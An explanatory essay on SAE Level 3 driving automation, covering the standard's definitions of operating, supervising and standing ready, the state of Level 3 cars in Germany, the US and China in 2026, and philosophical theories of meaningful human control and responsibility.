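# Driver control at SAE Level 3: operating a car, supervising it, and standing ready to take over

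## What a Level 3 system does and what it asks of the person in the driver's seat

At Level 3 a car's software does all of the driving, on certain roads and in certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system alerts them. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation wherever a typical human could drive). A level describes the feature that is switched on at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 0 on the driveway, Level 2 on a clear motorway and Level 3 in a motorway jam.

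### One motorway journey

Suppose a commuter owns a car with a Level 3 feature built for congested motorways. She drives from her house to the slip road and joins the queue. Up to this point she performs the entire dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for other vehicles and hazards, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination and route, and she makes those choices throughout the trip.

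A light on the dashboard shows that the system is available because the car is within what the standard calls its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system. The system will not engage outside these conditions. The driver must check that the car is fit for the trip and decide whether to switch the system on. She switches it on, takes her hands off the wheel and starts to read. The hardware and software that make up the automated driving system are now doing the whole dynamic driving task.

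How far the person in the driver's seat can relax depends on the car. Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* reports that in the American version of Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz system, this person could play games or watch videos on the central display but could not nap or change seats, and that a camera checked that they were fit to respond.

A few kilometres on, the lane markings fade. Our commuter does not have to notice, because the system has to work out whether the car is still within its operating conditions. SAE International gives the example of a system that gets through a short gap in the markings by using its map and following the car in front, and alerts the person only when the markings disappear for longer.

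Then the queue reaches a crash, with police directing cars around it. The system cannot handle this, so it issues a request to intervene, the alert that a Level 3 user must take over promptly. It keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts the book down, looks up and works out what is happening. She takes the wheel, steers round the wreck and drives the rest of the way to her exit herself.

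The standard calls her response the fallback. Somebody or something has to perform it whenever the system suffers a serious failure or the car leaves its operating conditions. A human can do so by driving on, as she did, or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. If a front tyre had burst instead, she would have felt the car pull to one side, taken the wheel, put the hazard lights on and stopped on the hard shoulder.

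SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond both to a request to intervene and to an evident failure of the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds. This is still a much narrower job than watching the road. It requires what the standard calls "receptivity", which is the ability to turn one's attention to a signal without having looked out for it.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4 side by side

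Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in what the person still has to do, though the cars look much alike from the next lane because they all steer themselves. This table condenses SAE International's much longer ones.

| | Who steers and sets the speed? | Who watches the road? | Who deals with a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 2** | The system | The driver, throughout | The driver, immediately |
| **Level 3** | The system | The system | The person in the driver's seat, on a request to intervene or an evident failure |
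| **Level 4** | The system | The system | The system |

A Level 2 system can hold the lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise it all the time. At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. If she is asleep when the motorway ends, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition without her help.

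Level 3 has the same entry as Level 4 in the second column, but its third column still lists a human. A Level 4 system must be guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Some Level 3 systems can do this when, say, there is an empty hard shoulder beside the car, but may be unable to on a stretch without one. SAE International keeps such a system at Level 3 however often it succeeds, and rejects labels like "partial Level 4", because the system still relies on a person some of the time. The person reading in the driver's seat has no obvious way of telling on which stretches the system needs her, so she has to be ready on all of them.

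If the person in the driver's seat never responds to the request to take over, the car may brake to a controlled stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system, because it takes effect after that system has disengaged or failed. A Level 4 system may also stop the car in its lane, but that system is still working and can be designed to consider whether stopping there is riskier than pulling off the road. The Level 3 failure mitigation strategy stops the car wherever it happens to be. This limits the damage from an unanswered request, but a stationary car in a live motorway lane is still a hazard, so the person still needs to respond. SAE's standard doesn't require manufacturers to include this feature, because it only defines terms.

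Carmakers also build backup systems into Level 3 cars. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* describes a Level 3 saloon from the Chinese maker Changan with backups for perception, control, power supply, communications, braking, steering and the link between car and person, so that it can slow down and stop safely after a critical system fails. These backups make the car safer, but it remains at Level 3 as long as its design relies on a person to handle some situations.

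The maker decides which level applies to a feature. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, so it reflects what the maker designed the feature to do and what role it designed for the user. A buyer can therefore learn her role from the "Level 3" label, but not how well the car drives.

### Which Level 3 cars exist in late 2026

Private buyers in Germany and the United States had more Level 3 cars to choose from two years ago than they have now. Mercedes-Benz was the first maker to meet the international requirements for a Level 3 system, in December 2021, and sold Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system first worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h. In the United States the limit stayed at 40 mph (64 km/h),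 and the system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight. It was the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers. The subscription cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

The facelifted S-Class and EQS arrived in 2026 without a Level 3 system. Mercedes blamed lukewarm demand and high production costs, and its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that the company came to Level 3 too early. Reports differ on what happens next. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, took Burzer to mean that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Auto.cz, which gives a fuller account, reports that the company said early in the year that it was working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h, and that its head of driver-assistance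 development said in June that it was not giving up on Level 3. The program therefore seems to be paused, though nobody has given a date for the successor.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 lasted about two years. It drove at up to 60 km/h on motorways, mostly in jams, and cost €6,000. TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*, citing the German trade paper Automobilwoche, reported that BMW would drop it with the 7 Series facelift of April 2026. According to S&P Global, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable and that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged.

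BMW has replaced its Level 3 system with a Level 2 system that allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, provided the driver keeps watching the road. At €1,450 on the iX3, the new system costs about a quarter as much as the old one and works at more than twice the speed, but the driver may no longer look away. Mercedes has made a similar switch. Both companies say they withdrew their Level 3 systems because of cost and because customers could seldom use them. Neither reason concerns whether a person who has been reading makes a good fallback, so the withdrawals should not count as evidence either way.

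China has gone the other way, though not as far as some reports suggest. On 15 December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved the country's first two Level 3 models for public roads. The Arcfox Alpha S, from the state-owned maker BAIC, may drive itself within a single lane at up to 80 km/h on designated highways and urban expressways in Beijing. A Changan saloon may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested areas of Chongqing. Both carry full licence plates, whereas earlier test cars had only testing permits. But a Changan manager told People's Daily that "consumers cannot yet operate these vehicles themselves": only the organisations in the pilot could run them, on set roads, and the public could book rides through an app. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, relaying the website Electrek, nevertheless describes both models as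 approved for sale.

Accounts also differ on what the driver may do. S&P Global writes that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3. But the chief engineer of BAIC's pilot programme, demonstrating the Arcfox on the Beijing–Taipei Expressway, told People's Daily that the driver can take both hands off the wheel and feet off the pedal. His account is the more direct evidence, at least for the pilot roads. According to the same report, the driver may look away "briefly" but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt. China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) quotes a looser description from Liu Fawang, deputy head of a centre under the ministry, who said that the driver need not monitor the road continuously and only has to respond when the system requests it. A driver could read these descriptions as allowing only a brief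 glance away, or as allowing twenty minutes with a book.

Work on a second batch of approvals was still under way in late October, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*. Meanwhile the trials are spreading:

- In Shanghai, licensed brands including BMW and IM Motors could test at up to 80 km/h on fast roads and urban expressways, on clear days and away from road works, as City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* reported early in the year.
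- Volkswagen announced a road-testing permit for Hefei in October. The permit does not cover sales, and the company is aiming for first deliveries in the second half of 2027.
- BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h and has put several cars on the road, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), published in December.

The BYD permit matters most for the human's role. A car covers about 14 metres per second at 50 km/h and about 33 at 120 km/h, so each second a person spends getting their bearings uses up more than twice as much road at the higher speed. The industry also expects to move beyond the pilot stage soon. Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026) reports that Changan's general manager, Zhao Fei, told a conference in October that he expects mass production of Level 3 cars by 2027, a forecast in which he has a commercial interest.

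Ford plans to offer eyes-off driving from 2028 as an optional extra on its cheaper electric models, according to a Reuters analysis relayed by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The first will be those built on its new Universal Electric Vehicle platform, which will also underpin a pickup priced at around $30,000. General Motors has announced a system for the Cadillac Escalade IQ by 2028, for use on 600,000 miles of mapped highway. Both plans could slip. Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025, and the head of Bosch's North American business said in January that the industry does not know whether Level 3 ever makes financial sense. But if Ford keeps to its plan, Level 3 will move from luxury saloons to cars that many more people can afford.

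### The question of control

In all of these designs, the user can still take over with the steering wheel. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over control when the user requests it, because the user may have to respond to a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for instance until the car is out of a tight bend.

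The commuter, ten minutes into her book, can take the wheel whenever she wants. But she doesn't know what is in the next lane, how fast the traffic ahead is moving or what the car is about to do, and the system is designed so that she doesn't have to. If the car hits someone at that moment, it will be true both that she could have taken the wheel and that she was not driving. Does being able to take the wheel give her control of the car in any sense that would make it fair to hold her responsible for what it does?

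## Operating, supervising and standing ready are three different roles

Whether anyone can fairly blame the commuter depends partly on what she was supposed to be doing while she read. At Level 3, the automated driving system operates the car, and the person in the driver's seat only has to be receptive. Most people would probably say that she was supervising the car, but SAE International uses that word only for a driver using a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. A Level 1 feature either steers or sets the speed, but not both.

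These definitions date from April 2021, and no newer edition has replaced them. SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization began a revision in August 2023, but the German standards institute's entry for the project lists no publication date.

### What the person does in each role

In the standard, operating a car means performing the whole dynamic driving task. Humans do this at Levels 0 to 2, and automated driving systems do it from Level 3 upwards. A woman using a Level 2 feature on the motorway is still operating her car while the software steers, because she watches the traffic and does whatever the feature does not. The standard calls her a driver, the same term it uses for someone driving a car with no automation.

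Supervising a feature is part of how a driver operates the car. The driver watches how the feature performs, responds when it does something inappropriate and performs the rest of the driving task. SAE International gives the example of adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If the feature lets the gap shrink in a bend, the driver notices and brakes. The standard treats "monitor" as too weak a word for this because monitoring covers only taking in and processing information. A driver who watched the gap close and did nothing would still be monitoring, but would not be supervising.

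| | Driving unaided (Level 0) | Supervising (Levels 1 and 2) | Standing ready (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The standard's name for the person** | Driver | Driver | Fallback-ready user |
| **Who operates the car?** | The driver | The driver, with the feature's help | The automated driving system |
| **What must the person watch?** | The road | The road and the feature | Nothing |
| **What prompts the person to act?** | What she sees on the road | What she sees on the road or in the feature's behaviour | A request to intervene or an evident failure |

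SAE International treats driver, Level 3 user and passenger as roles that do not overlap. The commuter was a driver on the slip road, a Level 3 user in the queue and a driver again once she took over to steer round the wreck. Under the standard's definition, she was not driving while she read, so anyone who wants to hold her responsible for what the car did during that time needs a different reason.

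### Noticing an alarm without watching for it

The standard calls receptivity "an aspect of consciousness". Its main example is a person who becomes aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without necessarily having monitored either. A driver using adaptive cruise control, by contrast, has to watch both the road and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and must not wait for an alert to learn that something is wrong.

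Every driver already relies on receptivity for some things. Hardly anyone driving an ordinary car monitors the tie rods, which connect the steering to the front wheels, but SAE International expects any driver to notice when one breaks. At Level 3, the person only has to be receptive in this way until she takes over.

The roles differ in who has the job of spotting hazards, not in whether the person looks away from the road. Ordinary drivers look away to tune the radio or read a sign, and the standard accepts that monitoring the road does not require watching it continuously. A Level 2 driver who glances at the radio still has the job of spotting hazards during the glance, while a Level 3 user does not have it even if she has put her book down and happens to be looking straight ahead.

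The fire-alarm comparison explains how a person can notice something she was not watching for, but it is less helpful for explaining what she does next. People can rehearse the simple response to a fire alarm, and they can leave the building without knowing where the fire is. After a request to intervene, the commuter must take over a demanding task partway through, on a road she has not looked at for ten minutes. The standard requires a Level 3 user to be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle", but this describes a general ability to drive, not an awareness of the traffic around her when the alert sounds.

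SAE International illustrates the idea with two failures. If a tyre bursts, the user must notice because she can feel the car pull to one side. If the glass falls out of the left door mirror on a free-flowing road, SAE does not expect her to notice, because nothing makes the loss apparent and the system drives just as well without the mirror.

The system may not need the broken mirror, but the commuter will as soon as she takes over and has to change lanes. She then has to deal with a breakage that was not her responsibility while she was reading, and she has to do it while driving.

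SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake calliper that makes the car pull to the left whenever it brakes. In its Level 2 example, the pull is slight, and the driver sees the car drifting and either corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system detects the drift, corrects it and continues in a reduced "limp-home" mode until it can stop safely. The standard gives no Level 3 version of this example. A Level 3 system would presumably correct the drift too, since it is doing the steering. But it isn't required to monitor every mechanical part, and someone absorbed in a book could easily miss a slight pull. Neither the system nor the person may therefore be responsible for noticing a fault that is serious but not obvious.

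According to SAE International, the commuter remains a Level 3 user even if she "improperly" falls asleep. The standard defines that user as someone who is receptive, but a role in the standard is the part that the design expects a person to play, whatever she is actually doing. Similarly, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

The sleeping commuter therefore has the role of fallback-ready user but is not ready to take over. Whether she has also breached a duty is a separate question. For people in the next lane, the Level 3 label means only that someone is supposed to be able to take over, not that anyone can. Carmakers can narrow this gap by monitoring the user. SAE International considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because it has seen no significant misuse of Level 1 features, and from Level 4 upwards the system can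 bring the car to a safe stop without help.

### Why supervising is a different skill from driving

Good drivers are not automatically good supervisors. A driver who approaches stationary traffic at 100 km/h without assistance brakes when she thinks it necessary. If a Level 2 feature is setting the speed, she first has to guess whether it will brake, and the obvious way to find out is to wait. The car needs about 130 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 55 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. If she expects the feature to start braking gently at 130 metres and it does not, she has a little over two and a half seconds, including her reaction time, before even hard braking comes too late.

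She could avoid the problem by always braking early, but then she might as well not have the feature. To get any use from it, she has to predict what it will do and notice when it doesn't do it. Ordinary driving gives her little practice at either.

A feature she is supervising may also stop working without notice. In one SAE International example, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature. The warning appears just as the feature switches itself off, and the driver has to resume steering immediately. In the matching Level 3 example, a radar sensor fails, and the system slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds so that the user can take over in an orderly way. The supervising driver therefore needs to already know what is around her, while the Level 3 user has a little time to find out.

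Much of what a supervising driver has to correct doesn't count as a system failure under the standard, which excludes momentary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. Such a feature can miss an obstacle and still be working as its maker intended, because the maker expected the driver to see it.

A crash in the Chinese province of Jiangxi in October 2025 shows what can happen when a driver fails to supervise. A Changan Qiyuan A07 was travelling along an expressway with its assistance system on, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The car did not detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane and hit it from behind, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official investigators named the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction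 as the primary causes. If the car had been running a Level 3 feature within its operating conditions, the system would have been responsible for detecting the trailer, and the driver could have looked elsewhere without neglecting any duty. One crash doesn't show how often supervising drivers stop paying attention, but there are good reasons to expect that they will.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several problems with having people supervise automated systems. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to handle whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch a machine that seldom goes wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain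 effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also lose manual skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong. Improving the machine makes this worse, because the operator gets even less practice.

The comparison with cars is imperfect. Bainbridge's operators were professionals whose employers could train them, whereas a car buyer may get little more than a manual. But a supervising driver on a busy motorway has more to look at than an operator facing a row of steady dials.

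In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 car drivers, who supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path. Reminders to pay attention kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, and neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. The researchers attributed the crashes to mistaken expectations, because the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

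A staged surprise on a test track differs from a month of commuting, and some of the drivers may have assumed that the experimenters would not let them hit anything solid. Still, the result casts doubt on the usual remedy of checking that the driver is looking ahead or holding the wheel. City News Service reports that some Chinese systems judged attention simply by sensing small pulls on the steering wheel. Drivers like those 21 could have passed such a check until impact.

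Level 3 removes part of this problem, because the driver no longer has to watch for rare failures. But Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies at Level 3 as much as at Level 2. A commuter who lets the system drive through every jam gets less practice at driving in jams, and is asked to take over just when the system meets something it cannot handle.

### The maker assigns the role

The manufacturer decides whether the person in the driver's seat must supervise the car or stand ready to take over, by setting the feature's level. Two companies could in principle install the same hardware and call one feature Level 2 and the other Level 3. The driver would then have to watch the road in one car but could read in the other.

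Drivers may find the difference hard to see. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) warn that users may find hands-off Level 2 systems, such as BMW's new one, even harder to tell apart from Level 3 than earlier Level 2 systems.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, has criticised the standard's reliance on design intent. He worries that a maker can assign the human role simply by declaring it. It can label a feature Level 2 and leave the driver to catch every mistake, however unrealistic that is. It can also label an unreliable feature Level 3 and tell the user she doesn't need to watch. Poor performance would not automatically change the label in either case.

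SAE International answers that the standard describes features and imposes no requirements on them. A feature may be Level 3 rather than Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a human, but that alone does not make it unsafe or "non-compliant". The standard also says that a company developing a Level 4 feature may not classify it as Level 2 merely because a test driver has to watch it during trials, since the level depends on the design intended for production. Outsiders, though, cannot easily check what a company intends.

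This seems a fair defence of the document, but other people build on it. In an interview published as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair said he wanted to keep the standard at a "high 'Constitution' level", with other task forces writing more specific definitions consistent with it. He meant that it should stay general, but the comparison is odd because a constitution is binding and the standard imposes no requirements.

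Kim and colleagues studied how people outside the SAE committee use the levels. They held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, all living in Europe, and supplemented it with press coverage and owner's manuals. They report that buyers encounter the levels in news stories and when choosing a car, carmakers use them in marketing, and policymakers use them when they start to draft rules, before turning to specific features. They mainly criticize the scale for combining what the system can do with what the human must do, and they would like future classifications to describe the two separately. The researchers acknowledge that seven people are a small sample, but readers can check this criticism against the standard, which uses a single digit for both.

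SAE International expects makers to explain a feature's limits in places such as the owner's manual. Kim and colleagues examined manuals for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise, and found that they used brand names but not the SAE levels, which define the driver's role. The manuals may still explain that role in other words, and Kim and colleagues doubt that drivers need to know much about the classification itself.

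Drivers need to know what their job is, and many seem not to. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, though no Level 3 car was yet on sale in Europe. The same study found that names containing "auto" or "automatic", rather than "assist", made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. A maker can therefore choose a name that suggests a different role from the one the SAE level assigns to the driver.

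Even the critics get the terms wrong. Kim and colleagues count lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 feature, but the standard excludes it from the scheme because it intervenes only momentarily.

The objection therefore still applies to anyone who infers a person's responsibility from the level alone, even if SAE International never claimed that this was possible. A maker's declaration that the commuter is the fallback does not ensure that she knows this, or that she could do the job if the alarm went off.

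### The wider sense of "supervise"

In ordinary speech, people can supervise work without watching it. A senior doctor supervises a junior one while asleep at home within reach of a phone, and a head teacher supervises staff whose lessons she rarely sees. In this sense, the commuter does supervise her car. SAE International warns that terms such as "drive" and "operate" can also have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones.

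SAE International does not quite keep to its own definition either. It reserves "supervise" for Levels 1 and 2, but describes the test driver of a Level 4 prototype as supervising the feature. Kim and colleagues offer "supervised automation" as a plain-language label, alongside "manual driving", "assisted driving" and "unsupervised automation". A reader could easily take "supervised automation" to include Level 3.

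The wide sense of "supervise" can mislead people after a crash. If a newspaper reports that the commuter was "supervising" the car when it hit someone, readers will want to know why she wasn't watching the road, even though the design allowed her not to. From here on, "supervise" means only watching a Level 1 or 2 feature, correcting its errors and completing the rest of the driving task. A Level 3 user stands ready to take over but does not supervise. SAE International strongly discourages using "control" to describe the respective roles of driver and system because the word has so many technical, legal and popular meanings.

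## What "control" can mean, and when it is meaningful

SAE International prefers to write about operating the car and performing the driving task because the word "control" can confuse readers in two ways in particular. Lawyers use "actual physical control" and "ability to control" in senses that may have little to do with an engineer's control loop. And someone who hears that the driver "does not have control" may conclude that no human has any authority over the car, which is false at Level 3.

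Anyone who still wants to use the word "control" should say what they mean by it. SAE International follows the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who wrote in 2015 that speakers should first describe the control system they mean: its goals, inputs, processes and outputs, as far as a human designer has determined them, and then the authority people or computers have over the rest.

For the commuter's car, the goal is to follow the queue without hitting anything. The inputs come from sensors, a map, and any force she puts on the wheel or pedals. Software turns these into a path and a speed, and the outputs are steering, braking and acceleration. The designers settled most of this before she bought the car. Within what they left open, the software has the authority to decide when to brake, and she has the authority to switch the system on and to take the wheel back. Whether she was in control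 therefore depends on which of these things "control" refers to.

### Four senses of the word

To an engineer, control means regulating something by measuring and correcting it, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. SAE International reserves the word for this sense, calling steering "lateral vehicle motion control" and speeding up and slowing down "longitudinal vehicle motion control". While the commuter reads, the automated driving system does both.

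SAE International follows the psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided a driver's effort into strategic, tactical and operational parts. Strategic effort goes into deciding whether, when and where to travel, tactical effort into manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational effort into the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. The commuter keeps only the strategic part. This gives her some control over the trip, but a taxi passenger has as much, and people don't blame the passenger when the driver runs a red light.

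Control can also mean the authority to override. The commuter has this authority throughout the journey, even when she can't use it. For example, she would still have it if she fell asleep.

The law uses "control" in its own senses. A statute may apply to anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, and courts have applied such wording to drunk people in cars they were not driving. The phrase's scope depends on the purpose of the rule, so a finding of physical control under one statute doesn't determine who is to blame for a crash.

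Finally, by "control" people may mean whatever relation between a person and an outcome makes it fair to hold the person responsible. This is the sense that matters for the commuter. Regulating the car's motion, having authority to override the car and being in physical control of it may all be evidence of this relation, but none of them is the relation itself. Suppose someone argues that she could have taken the wheel, so she had control, so the crash was her fault. They are using "control" first to mean authority and then to mean responsibility, and they need to give a reason for moving from one to the other.

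### Guiding a car and being able to redirect it

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza draw a distinction that helps examine that move. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they describe a woman who turns her car to the right. The car goes right because she decides to turn and steers it, which they call guidance control. She could also have steered it left, and they call this power to make the car go either way regulative control.

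Ordinary drivers both guide the car and have the power to make it go elsewhere, so Fischer and Ravizza separate the two with the example of a driving-school car. The pupil steers right. Her instructor has a second set of controls but is content with the turn and does nothing. If she had tried to go anywhere else, he would have turned the car right himself. The pupil therefore guides the car but has no power to make it go elsewhere. Fischer and Ravizza think she can still be responsible for the turn, because it came from her own decision and the instructor played no part in it.

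Guidance control requires that the process producing the action be the person's own and that it respond to reasons. The pupil responds to reasons if she recognises them in a way others can understand and would act on at least some of them. For example, she would brake if a child ran out. A driver having an epileptic seizure would not, so he doesn't guide the car even if his hands turn the wheel.

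In the Level 3 car, the software is in the pupil's position and the commuter is in the instructor's. The car follows a bend because the software has processed the lane markings. She made no decision about the bend and may not know it is there. Like the instructor, she can make the car do something else. But a driving instructor watches the road, so people would blame him if he let his pupil hit a cyclist. They would be slower to blame him if the driving school had told him to read the paper until a buzzer sounded.

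The commuter's power to intervene is meaningful only if she can notice a danger, understand it and act before the harm happens. Suppose the system fails to detect a motorcyclist it will hit in two seconds, so it raises no alarm. The commuter is reading and has no reason to look up, so she doesn't notice the danger either. The steering wheel works and she is entitled to turn it, but that doesn't protect the motorcyclist. When the system does raise an alarm, her power to intervene depends on how much warning it gives, which she doesn't control.

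Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case in which a man sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save the child, and walks on. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have stopped him. They conclude that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for failing to try. By the same reasoning, if a request to intervene comes too late for anyone to prevent a crash, the commuter is not responsible for failing to prevent it, though she may still be responsible for the lesser fault of ignoring the request.

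Many philosophers reject Fischer and Ravizza's verdict on the driving-school pupil because they hold that responsibility requires a real alternative, which she lacked. This dispute makes little difference to the commuter's case. When the system makes an error without raising an alarm, she neither guides the car into it nor has time to steer out of it, so she is not responsible for that movement on either view.

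She did control some earlier events, however. She switched the system on, and she might have done so after a sleepless night. Fischer and Ravizza hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash he could no longer avoid, because he was in control when he decided to drink. Similarly, if the commuter sleeps through an alert, her responsibility could go back to when she settled down to read while struggling to stay awake.

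### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on Fischer and Ravizza's work to develop a theory of "meaningful human control". The phrase was already common in debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared that a human might formally take part in a decision without really influencing it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) restates the theory, applies it to cars, and brings together the results of a project that ran at Delft University of Technology from 2017 to 2021.

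The Delft team wants to prevent responsibility gaps, in which something goes wrong and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who should answer for it. They interpret control in the 1949 and 1968 road traffic conventions as one operator's ability to steer a vehicle directly. Their own theory sets two conditions for control, tracking and tracing, and a system can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

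Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Reasons" here include intentions, plans and goals, some of them moral. One way to check for tracking is to ask whether the car would behave differently if those reasons were different. For example, if the car would slow down when the council lowered the speed limit because a school had opened nearby, it tracks one of the council's reasons, even though nobody from the council has ever operated it.

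Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and that others may hold them morally responsible for its behaviour. This requires practical skill as well as knowledge, so a user who knows the manual but freezes when the alarm sounds meets the condition only in part. The theory does not specify whether the car also tracks this person's reasons.

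The phrase "relevant reasons of the relevant people" doesn't specify whom a designer should consider. Two members of the team, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, therefore developed a "proximity scale of reasons" and applied it to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. The scale ranks reasons by how close they are to a particular movement of the car. An intention to brake now is very close, and is usually held by the person in the driver's seat. Her plan to get home is further away and more general. Traffic laws and a society's values are further away still.

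The scale is useful when reasons conflict. Suppose the commuter looks up from her book, mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and jerks the wheel to the left, where a van is passing. Her closest reason is to go left. Her more distant reasons are to get home unhurt and, presumably, to leave the van's driver unhurt too. If the car turns left, it follows her closest reason but goes against the others. A car that resisted the turn would give her less direct control but track her reasons better overall.

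More human intervention does not always produce more meaningful human control. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to yield control when the driver intervenes, which is sensible if a suspension part has broken but would be disastrous for the van.

### Scoring a handover

For tracing, the Delft team devised an "evaluation cascade". An assessor scores each person who might be in control on a six-point scale, up to a maximum of 5, for four aspects:

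- the exertion of operational control over the vehicle;
- the involvement of a human;
- that human's ability to understand and use the system;
- that human's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

The assessor takes the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, then works down the table, carrying forward the lowest of these scores so far. An early low score therefore limits the running score in every later row. In a demonstration on a dual-mode car, the highest scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the car scored 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that it was fairly easy to establish who or what was operating the car. The low scores came from people's limited understanding of the system's effects and of their own moral role.

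Both conditions can be applied to the moment when the commuter's car reaches the crash and signals her to take over. The three parties that matter most are the commuter as user, the maker and the regulator.

The system tracks the regulator's reason indirectly and the maker's directly. The regulator wants every car to follow the police officer's signals. The system can't read them, but it detects that it needs help and asks a human who can to take over, so the regulator's reason still influences what the car does. The maker wants the system to stop driving where it was not meant to drive, and the request to intervene serves that aim.

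The user wants to get home unhurt, and whether the car tracks that reason depends on how much warning it gives her. It does if it slows down and keeps driving until she has understood the scene. But if it hands over after a few seconds, with cones ahead and traffic on both sides, it serves the maker's reason at the expense of hers, even when the request to intervene works as designed.

The table below gives illustrative scores for tracing at the same moment. They assume a conscientious user who has owned the car for a month, and a maker that regards anything after the alert as the user's responsibility.

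| | User | Maker | Regulator | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operational control** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (the system) | 5 |
| **Human involvement** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Understanding of the system** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Understanding of own responsibility** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The method works only with a correction to the top row. The rule uses the highest human score, but no human is steering when the alert sounds. Applied literally, the rule would give zero to every car that is driving itself, so the score in the table is for the automated driving system instead.

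The user gets 4 for responsibility because she knows she has to respond. She gets only 2 for understanding because she has never met this situation and can't tell why the system can't continue. Real users may not do much better. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an inventory of driving tasks that showed a critical gap, centred on Level 3, between what automation requires of drivers and what they can do. They also held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. Some doubted that anyone could teach this.

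The handover's final score of 4 out of 5 is misleading because the score for understanding comes from the maker and the score for responsibility comes from the user, whereas tracing requires one person who has both. If the assessor takes the lower of the last two scores for each party, the user, the maker and the regulator all get 2. The cascade can therefore miss the gap it is meant to find, in which the engineers understand the system but the user is responsible.

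### When the driver has no control at all

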